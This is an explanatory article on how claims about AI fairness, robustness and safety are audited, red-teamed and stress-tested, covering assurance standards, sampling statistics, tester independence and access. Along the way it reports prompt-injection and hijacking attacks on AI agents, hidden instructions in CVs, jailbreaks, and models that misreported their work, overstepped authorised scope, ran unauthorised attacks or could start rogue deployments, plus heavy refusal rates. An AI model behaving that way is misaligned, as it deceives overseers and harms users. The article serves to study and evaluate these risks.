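# Audits, red-teaming and stress tests of claims that AI systems are fair, robust and safe

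## What is being checked, and what counts as a check

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems claim, for example, that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, that a medical alert keeps working in a new hospital, or that a chatbot will refuse to help a criminal. Audits, red-teaming and stress tests are the main ways of checking such claims. In an audit, an assessor compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for inputs or situations in which the system fails. A stress test measures how performance changes when conditions get harder or differ from those in which the developer built the system. Auditing comes mostly from accounting, red-teaming from the military and computer security, and stress testing from engineering and banking.

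A claim must be definite to be checked, and sales language seldom is. IntelliVision, a Californian company whose facial recognition software is used in home security systems, claimed that its product performed with zero gender or racial bias. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had no evidence for this. It also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and variants generated from them, rather than on millions of faces as the company claimed. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. Alleging that the company lacked evidence for its bias claim is weaker than alleging that the software was biased, but it is also much easier, because "zero bias" doesn't specify a figure that could be disproved.

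### From a statement to a claim

Vendors make statements such as "our hiring tool is free of bias", "our alert detects sepsis early" (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection), and "our model will not help with serious crime". No test could show these statements to be false as they stand, because the vendor can always reply that it meant something else by "bias", "early" or "help". A testable claim rules out that reply in advance. The table shows the six entries that do most to make a claim testable, filled in for three invented products with invented numbers.

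| Entry | Hiring tool | Sepsis alert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2, advancing every applicant who scores 70 or more | Release 3.1, firing at a risk score of 6 | Build of 1 September 2026, with the vendor's filters on |
| Population | All applicants for warehouse jobs | Adult inpatients without sepsis on admission | Requests for practical help with 200 listed crimes |
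| Setting | One employer, two US states | General wards of four named hospitals, with alerts recorded but hidden from staff | Public chat service, ordinary account, up to 50 attempts per crime |
| Measure | Impact ratio: women's selection rate divided by that of men, the most-selected group | Share of sepsis cases with an alert at least three hours before the first antibiotic; share of other patients with an alert | Number of crimes for which testers obtain an answer that two specialists judge usable |
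| Threshold | At least 0.80 | At least 80%; at most 10% | Zero |
| Date | January to June 2026 | January to June 2026 | 7 to 18 September 2026 |

Each entry prevents a particular way of evading the check. The hiring tool's cut-off score belongs with the version because changing it to 85 may considerably change the proportions of men and women the same software selects. The sepsis claim needs two thresholds, since an alert that fires for every patient catches every case. The number of attempts matters for the language model because such models' answers vary from one run to the next, and a model that refuses a request nine times may grant it on the tenth.

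The rewritten claims are much narrower than the slogans. "Free of bias" has become a claim about one comparison between two groups at one employer over six months, and a bank in another country can learn little from it. A vendor may reasonably dislike losing the broad claim, even though it only appeared to cover the bank.

The FTC has made something close to this template legally binding on one company. The order in *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp* bars the company from claiming accuracy or lack of bias unless it has "competent and reliable testing" when it makes the claim. Qualified people must have run the testing objectively, using methods that experts in the field accept. IntelliVision must also document the dates and results, the method, the source and number of images, the number of different people in them, any alterations to the images, whatever demographic and skin-tone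 information it collected, and anything that contradicts the result. The list covers population, measure and date well, but it has no explicit entry for the software version or a pass mark. A tester who borrows it should add both.

### What evidence would refute it

The hiring and sepsis claims are about rates, so a single failure does not refute them. An impact ratio of 0.80 allows for some qualified women being rejected, and the sepsis claim allows for some patients being missed. Refuting either claim takes a count over many cases, with a result so far below the threshold that an unlucky choice of cases is an unlikely explanation. Sometimes an outsider already has such a count. *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that tests by NIST, the US standards institute, undermined the company's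 claims.

"Will not help with serious crime" is a claim that something never happens, so one verified usable answer refutes it. No number of refusals can prove it, but refusals can limit how high the failure rate is likely to be. If testers draw *n* requests at random from a defined pool and the model refuses all of them, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at the usual 95% level solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. After 300 refusals out of 300, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. This limit applies only to requests drawn at random, whereas a criminal can try many requests and keep whatever works. A "never" claim is therefore more honestly stated as a report of effort, such as "ten chemists with 40 hours each obtained nothing usable", and the value of that report depends on who the chemists were and how hard they tried.

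Other claims concern an organisation's procedures, such as "we test every release for bias before it ships". A tester tries to refute these with records and interviews, looking for a release with no test report, a report dated after the launch, or an engineer who says that nobody ran the test. IntelliVision's statement about millions of faces was also a claim about what the company had done, so checking it meant examining the training data rather than the software's error rate.

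Evidence about a company's practices does not establish how its model behaves, or vice versa. Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a company can keep excellent governance records and still deploy a hiring model with biased results. A careless company can also deploy a fair model by luck. Vendors often combine both kinds of claim in one sentence ("our model will not help with crime, because we red-team every release"), and it is sensible to test each claim separately.

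### Five kinds of check

People in the field use the names of these checks loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. The easiest way to tell the checks apart is by the question the tester is trying to answer.

| Check | The tester's question | On the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Does this system or organisation meet these stated criteria? | An assessor computes the impact ratio from the employer's records, compares it with 0.80 and reports a conclusion |
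| Red-teaming | Can someone who is trying make it fail, and how? | Testers hide instructions in white text in a CV to push a weak applicant to the top |
| Stress test | How much does performance change when conditions do? | Testers rerun the tool on CVs from another country, or with long career gaps |
| Benchmark | How does it score on a fixed set of tasks, next to other systems? | Several vendors' tools rank the same 5,000 CVs, and a scorer compares the rankings with those of experienced recruiters |
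| Certification | Will an authorised body attest that a product or organisation meets a published standard? | A certifier inspects the vendor's policies and records and issues a certificate |

Red-teaming finds failures but does not, on its own, measure how common they are in ordinary use, because the testers were looking for them. A benchmark produces a score on tasks chosen in advance. That score can support or undermine a claim only once someone has specified what score the claim requires and explained why the tasks resemble the real ones. An audit can use any of the other checks as evidence.

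Definitions of an audit differ on whether the auditor must be independent. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as systematic, evidence-based and independent, yet it also refers to internal audits by a company's own team, which outsiders tend not to find credible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) asks for a "qualified party" in its general definition and adds independence when it defines audits of the leading AI developers. It uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system's properties, and "assessment" for any activity that includes either. Measuring a failure rate is therefore evaluation, and it becomes verification only when the rate is checked against a threshold stated in a claim.

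Certification causes the most misunderstanding among buyers. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers governance structures, policies, risk management and documentation. On Brown's account, a certificate is evidence that the organisation runs a conforming management system, but not evidence about the accuracy or fairness of any particular product. A vendor who produces the certificate when asked whether a tool is biased has therefore not answered the question.

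### Roles in an assurance engagement

Accountants have spent decades on the problem of how one party can vouch for another's statement to a third. The standard that they use for matters other than past financial results is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It was not written with AI in mind, but nothing in its structure depends on the subject being money. There are five roles, and the sepsis alert shows how they might fall:

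- The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. Here that is the vendor of the alert.
- The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria to it and produces a result. This might be a university laboratory that counts early alerts in hospital records, or the vendor's own statisticians.
- The engaging party agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner. A hospital group might do this, or a regulator, or the vendor.
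- The practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in the result.
- The intended users make decisions on the strength of the report: hospitals choosing an alert, for instance, or an insurer.

The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, but the other roles can overlap. IAASB accepts that in many engagements the responsible party also does the measuring and commissions the practitioner, so a vendor can measure its own product and choose who checks it without breaking the rules. IAASB calls an engagement an attestation engagement if someone other than the practitioner does the measuring, and a direct engagement if the practitioner does it. Readers of an AI audit should find out which kind it was, because the figures in an attestation engagement originally came from someone other than the practitioner.

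A practitioner must also decline work that cannot end in a meaningful conclusion. The criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable (different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results), neutral and understandable, and IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations". "Free of bias" fails these requirements before anyone runs a test. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the practitioner can check that aspect alone, and the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. A practitioner can properly narrow "free of bias" in this way to an impact ratio for men and women.

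The criteria are the weakest part of AI audits. Brown's firm, BABL AI, works in AI auditing and campaigned for regulators to adopt ISAE 3000. He has an interest in the standard's success, so his account of where it struggled deserves some weight. He writes that in the first audits of large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act, firms coped with procedural questions but found almost no ready criteria for how the algorithms behaved, and each firm wrote its own. Two firms could therefore examine the same platform honestly and disagree.

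Most accountants will also need a statistician and a clinician to judge a sepsis alert, but the practitioner remains responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on the use of outside experts, and the changes apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A practitioner can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that, for example, the vendor's statement about its alert is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion in a negative form, that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is wrong.

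Limited and reasonable assurance differ in the work the practitioner must do. In a limited engagement on the sepsis alert, the practitioner might interview the vendor's staff, check that the totals look plausible and sample a few records. In a reasonable one, the practitioner would also have to understand the controls over how the vendor produced its figures, confirm by more than asking that those controls exist, and test whether they work if the conclusion relies on them. IAASB does not expect practitioners to quantify the level of assurance. Limited assurance in particular ranges from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so the summary of procedures in a limited assurance report matters more than the label. Practitioners may not switch levels for convenience, or issue limited assurance because they failed to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance. Criteria that are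 unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for both, so a claim that is too vague for reasonable assurance is also too vague for limited assurance.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively and most of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues use the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to do. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading developers, and place reasonable assurance at the second.

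### Chance: sampling error, misses and power

Suppose testers review 100 sepsis cases and find that the alert fired early in 80. Another 100 cases from the same wards would probably have given a different number, such as 77 or 84. This chance variation is called sampling error. It is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For 80 out of 100, the standard formula gives an interval of roughly 72% to 88%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many cases, and with ten times as many, 800 out of 1,000, it narrows to 77.5% to 82.5%.

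A result of 80 out of 100 neither establishes nor refutes a vendor's claim of "at least 80%". The uncertainty is greater with small groups. If a hiring tool advances 40 of 200 men and 12 of 75 women, the impact ratio is exactly 0.80, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 1.44, which is compatible with either a severe disadvantage or an advantage to women. Before looking at any data, the parties should agree whether a pass means that the measured figure meets the threshold or that the whole interval does.

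The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten altered copies of one photograph provide less evidence than photographs of ten different people, which is a good reason for the FTC to want records of both the number of images and the number of different people.

A false alarm is a warning when there is no problem, and a miss (or false negative) is a real problem that goes undetected. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, an alert that exactly meets both thresholds in the table catches 40 of them (80%) and misses 10. It also fires for 95 of the 950 patients without sepsis, so nurses see 135 alerts, of which about three in ten are real. An advertisement could truthfully quote the 80% and omit the false alarms.

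A test can report a fault that a system doesn't have or miss one that it does. A tester who runs 20 separate comparisons at the 95% confidence level on a faultless hiring tool should expect about one of them to show a fault by chance. Accountants call the risk of missing a fault detection risk, and it is the only part of the risk of a wrong conclusion that the practitioner directly controls. Statisticians use its complement, power, which is the probability that a test finds a fault of a given size if the fault is there.

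Suppose the sepsis alert catches 70% of cases early but is claimed to catch at least 80%, and testers will call the claim refuted only if the whole confidence interval lies below 80%. With 50 sepsis cases, they will refute the claim about 32% of the time. With 200 cases, they will refute it about 88% of the time, but if one patient in 20 has sepsis, finding that many cases takes the records of 4,000 patients. "We found no problem" is hardly evidence when it comes from the smaller test, and readers can't tell how large the test was if the report omits the sample size.

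The output of language models and some other systems varies from run to run, so evaluators also have to decide how many runs make a sufficient sample. Brown lists this among the questions on which assurance practitioners have no settled guidance.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what the claim is about. A large sample reduces sampling error but doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. IAASB notes that one assessor might judge customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both could count correctly and still reach different answers.

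The sepsis alert is claimed to be early, meaning that it fires before doctors suspect sepsis. Checking whether it fired before the diagnosis appeared in the patient's record doesn't test this claim, because doctors often start antibiotics on suspicion and enter the diagnosis hours later. If the software uses antibiotic orders as an input, it will fire reliably in that gap and score very well, even though the doctors have already acted. Testing it on ten thousand patients would give the score a narrow confidence interval, but the score would still measure how quickly the alert follows the doctors' suspicion.

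The table therefore measures time from the first antibiotic. But once the alert is live, a nurse who responds promptly gives the antibiotic sooner, which makes a useful alert look late. To avoid this, the "setting" entry specifies that the software records its alerts without showing them to staff.

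## Who does the testing: developers, hired assessors and outsiders

Accounting rules let a vendor choose who checks it, and much AI testing involves no outside checker. People in the field classify testing by the tester's relation to the developer. First-party testing is done by the developer, second-party testing by an assessor the developer hires, and third-party testing by someone independent of the developer, such as a university group, a newspaper or a state laboratory.

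Some testers fit none of these labels well. METR, a US non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives it access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines independence by what an evaluator is able to do. The evaluator must be free to choose methods, interpret results and report them without undue influence from the developer or from suppliers of computers and data. It must also have the means to run and repeat the tests and to keep working over time. Even some state bodies don't meet this definition. In a 2025 joint exercise by the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore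 and the UK led the testing, and the paper found no record of Kenya running a model.

The table gives the usual position of each kind of tester. Individual contracts vary.

| | Developer (first party) | Hired assessor (second party) | Independent tester (third party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Training data, earlier versions, past failures | Whatever the contract opens up | The public product, unless the developer or a law opens more |
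| Time | From the first training run onwards | Days or weeks, mostly just before release | Unlimited after release, little before it |
| Incentives | Wants to launch on schedule, but suffers if the product fails in public | Wants the next contract | Wants a finding worth publishing, and often wants access again |
| Choice of questions | Free, within what managers will fund | Agreed with the client | Free on the public product, negotiated on anything else |
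| Publication | Free, and free to stay silent | Client usually reviews first | Free on the public product, often subject to review on unreleased models |

### The case for testing by the developer

Internal testers can examine a model during training, compare it with last week's version, and ask engineers why they changed the training data. Outsiders generally see a nearly finished product for a short time. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, describes one example. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's flagship model on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio therefore had 18 days in total, including one week with the versions closest to release.

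Timetables like this are fairly common. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers to state the longest period of continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before a release. OpenAI answered more than two weeks, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI more than three. Elon Musk's company xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

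Some tests also need more equipment than outsiders have. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Finding out meant doing that training on a large scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and skills for this. OpenAI therefore ran the training itself and had outside assessors review the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Reviewers in this position can catch a badly designed experiment, but they mostly have to trust that the developer ran it as described.

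The developer can also refuse to release the model, whereas an outsider can only warn. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain also described a trade-off in which making the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks made it less inclined to stop and ask for permission. An outsider who saw only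 the finished model would have had trouble connecting the overreach with OpenAI's decision to make it more persistent.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the cancelled launch a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI cancelled it the day before its annual developer conference. The episode is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but much weaker evidence of how strict the company's safety standards are, because everything public about the tests comes from OpenAI. Jain said that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the press accounts do not name.

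OpenAI launched the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, rates it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That sounds close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in the released model, but nobody outside the company can tell without figures for GPT-6.1.

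Developers can choose whether to hold back a release when doing so is voluntary. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, once promised to pause training if its models advanced beyond its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February 2026.

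Developers know less about fairness than about most other properties, because fairness depends on where a customer uses the model. The company that builds a general-purpose language model doesn't know which employers will rank CVs with it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that providers should study how their design choices affect fairness and disclose whom they supply, while the businesses that deploy the model should evaluate it in context, since they are closer to its users. For the hiring tool, the insider best placed to test fairness is therefore the employer, who holds the applicants' records.

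### The case for outsiders

Harming customers may eventually hurt a developer too, so it has some reason to test honestly. But it benefits immediately from launching on time, while the harm may come later, fall on people who aren't its customers or never be traced to the product. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers of a company's own publications can seldom tell whether it softened or withheld a negative finding. Even honest internal teams test only for the failures they have thought of.

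Outside testers do find faults that developers then fix. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. Its testers combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI itself, in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack would have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws in the released version, so the public was exposed to them for a time. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's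 safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to engineering fixes.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra found a weakness before release. OpenAI uses a separate filter to block dangerous requests and also trains the model to refuse them. With the filter off, an early version of the model hardly ever refused one set of hazardous requests, although previous models had always refused them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. When switched on, the filter blocked these requests throughout, so users would have been at risk only if someone had got round it.

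These cases show that outside testers add something, but not how much. Most of the accounts come from developers, who have more reason to publicise a fault they fixed in a day than one they left alone. A fair comparison would also need a count of the faults that internal teams catch first, and nobody has published one.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, 183 evaluations from after release, and interviews with developers. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics, non-profits and other third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers could report with authority on where the training data came from, what training cost,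 and who moderated content. Developers said they tended to give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

Insiders and outsiders can also reach different conclusions when they test what seems to be the same property. After its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

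Both results may be correct, since the situations differed. A developer that has just had one kind of failure will naturally test for it, but a good score on that test is weak evidence about related failures. A buyer who read only OpenAI's announcement would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### Developers testing each other's models

A rival developer has the skills of an internal testing team but not its loyalty to the company that built the model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

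Anthropic reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily than its own models with simulated requests for harmful help, while o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted attempts to extract their hidden instructions well but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and got more wrong.

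Whether a 70% refusal rate is a fault depends on the criteria, and the two companies had not agreed any in advance. The comparison was also uneven, because a developer designs its tests around faults that it has seen in its own models and has probably already trained against. Each company tested the other's models after release and needed its consent. The exercise did show that two competitors could exchange unflattering results without a regulator, and each published some results that favoured the other. If such testing became routine, though, the companies could go easy on each other.

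### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment on who should choose and pay AI auditors. The closest evidence is from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from a licensed environmental auditor, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator. Of 473 plants, 233 were randomly assigned to the new arrangement and 240 kept the old one.

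Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges then did "back-checks", repeating the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their figures matched the back-checks. The researchers also had independent measurements taken at plants under the old arrangement, so that they could check the auditors' figures in both groups.

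Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new arrangement then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a modest shift compared with how much plants typically differ), with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This is probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, which could include closure, for extreme violations, and truthful reports made those harder to hide.

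The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. An AI regulator that copied only the central pool might get a smaller effect, or none.

The main lesson applies fairly well to AI. Licensed professionals with a numerical standard and a simple instrument still reported the results their clients wanted, and AI assessors have vaguer standards, which leave more room for the same pressure. Back-checks carry over too, since a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same saved version of a model, allowing for variation between runs.

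Other parts transfer badly to AI. Random assignment needs many auditors who can do the same job, and only a handful of groups can test a leading model for, say, biological risk. Gujarat's auditors had a legal right to enter the plants, and their reports went to a regulator that could act on them, while most evaluators of advanced AI work by invitation. The misconduct in Gujarat was writing down false numbers, which a second measurement exposes. An AI assessor under pressure can leave out an embarrassing finding while keeping every number accurate, and a back-check of the published numbers wouldn't reveal the omission.

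### Who decides what the public reads

Publication terms could allow a developer to keep an outside assessor's findings from the public. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. Assessors may use their work for research and academic publication, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing it. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published critical detail under these terms, but readers cannot tell what a review removed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it also has the final say on which parts of an assessor's findings appear in its system cards.

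METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers the risk that AI agents working inside a developer might start running on their own without human knowledge or permission, which METR calls a rogue deployment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to shut them down.

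The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response. In the other terms the companies kept considerable power:

- Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end but not whether others started.
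- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted this in the report only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that some interesting supporting details disappeared without any note.

METR says that its dependence on good working relations with the companies influenced both the design (the silent exit, for example) and smaller judgement calls, such as how hard to push back on redactions. In some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly ..." to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.

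METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weakly supported claim is usually good practice. But readers can't tell which claims METR dropped because they were weak and which it might have kept if it would never need the company again. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, since few assessors do, and a report that doesn't mention such pressure probably isn't freer of it. The missing comparisons are a definite loss to readers, because a customer choosing between two developers would want them.

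Other evaluators describe the same pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to accept evaluators with full editorial control, and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. A company that excluded one group for its criticism would then still be evaluated by the others.

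### Who pays

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the assessor. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. Critics usually point to conflicts of interest in other industries. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could shop around for the credit rating they wanted. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the result. That removes the most direct financial incentive for a favorable finding, but assessors may still hope for another contract, which was also the main pressure on the auditors in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues suggest further safeguards: disclosure of financial ties, standard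 terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. The leading companies would each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment, and it's the model closest to what worked in Gujarat. The money would still come from the industry, which could cut it off or influence who qualifies as an assessor. A fixed formula for contributions and seats for civil society on the governing body would reduce that risk. A harder problem is that a company could refuse to admit the assessor the fund chooses. Contributors would have to commit in advance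 to admitting whomever the fund sends and giving them enough access to do the work.

AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so they need no fees from developers. AISI can also afford elaborate tests. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, ran the models against it with their cyber safeguards disabled, and published the results two weeks after GPT-6.2's release. The objection to state testing is that the tester follows the government's priorities. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias, so a British job applicant worried about bias in a hiring tool must look elsewhere. Several states with different priorities can test the same models, which partly answers the objection.

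A government can instead order developers to buy outside tests. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires them to be assessed. Bauer-Kahan, who backed California's two new laws on evaluators, thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show.

Donors have supported much independent testing so far, but Koivula and Tlaie call this money unpredictable and too scarce for the scale of the work. Donors also have their own views about which risks matter. But a grant gives the evaluator control over its resources for as long as it lasts, so when Adan and colleagues rated that control, they counted philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own resources. They counted free credits from an AI company as only partly the evaluator's, because the company can withdraw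 them. Grants are probably the best funding for testing products that are already public, where the tester needs no one's permission, but they don't give testers access to a developer's systems before release.

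## What the tester is allowed to see

Testers can find only faults that show up in what they can examine. People in the field grade access to the model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box.

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and sees only the outputs, as a customer does. That is enough to catch a hiring tool that scores a CV lower when only the name changes from a man's to a woman's.

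Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the raw score behind a decision or the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. Suppose the hiring tool reports only "advance" or "reject", and men and women advance at equal rates. A tester who could see the scores, and not just the decisions, might find that most of the successful women cleared the cut-off by a single point, so raising it slightly would reject them.

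White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input). Most modern models compute in layers, each passing its results to the next, and a white-box tester can read the activations at every layer. The tester can also change the model. Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests may leave it able to answer them, though a black-box tester might see only refusals. A tester with the weights can check by training the model a little further to see whether it starts answering.

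### Access beyond the model

Some faults lie outside the model, and others appear only with more effort than a short test allows. The examples in this table are invented.

| Access to | A fault it can reveal | Why less access hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The 5,000 CVs in a benchmark were also in the training data, so the score is inflated | The tool simply appears to do well |
| Logs | The sepsis alert was offline for nine nights in March | It works normally when testers run it on saved records |
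| Staff | An engineer remembers a worse test result that nobody wrote up | The files contain only the good result |
| Documents | A reassuring conclusion rests on weak evidence | The published summary gives only the conclusion |
| Time | A specialist needs three weeks to find a way round the safeguards | A five-day test ends with nothing to report |
| Computing power | An AI agent misbehaves in one run out of 1,000 | 100 runs have about a 90% chance of showing nothing |

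Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 drew on a survey about how people used the company's models, which is a real example of the weak evidence in the fourth row. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, how detailed its questions were and how it was framed. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Testing the model would not have exposed these problems, since the fault was in the company's reasoning.

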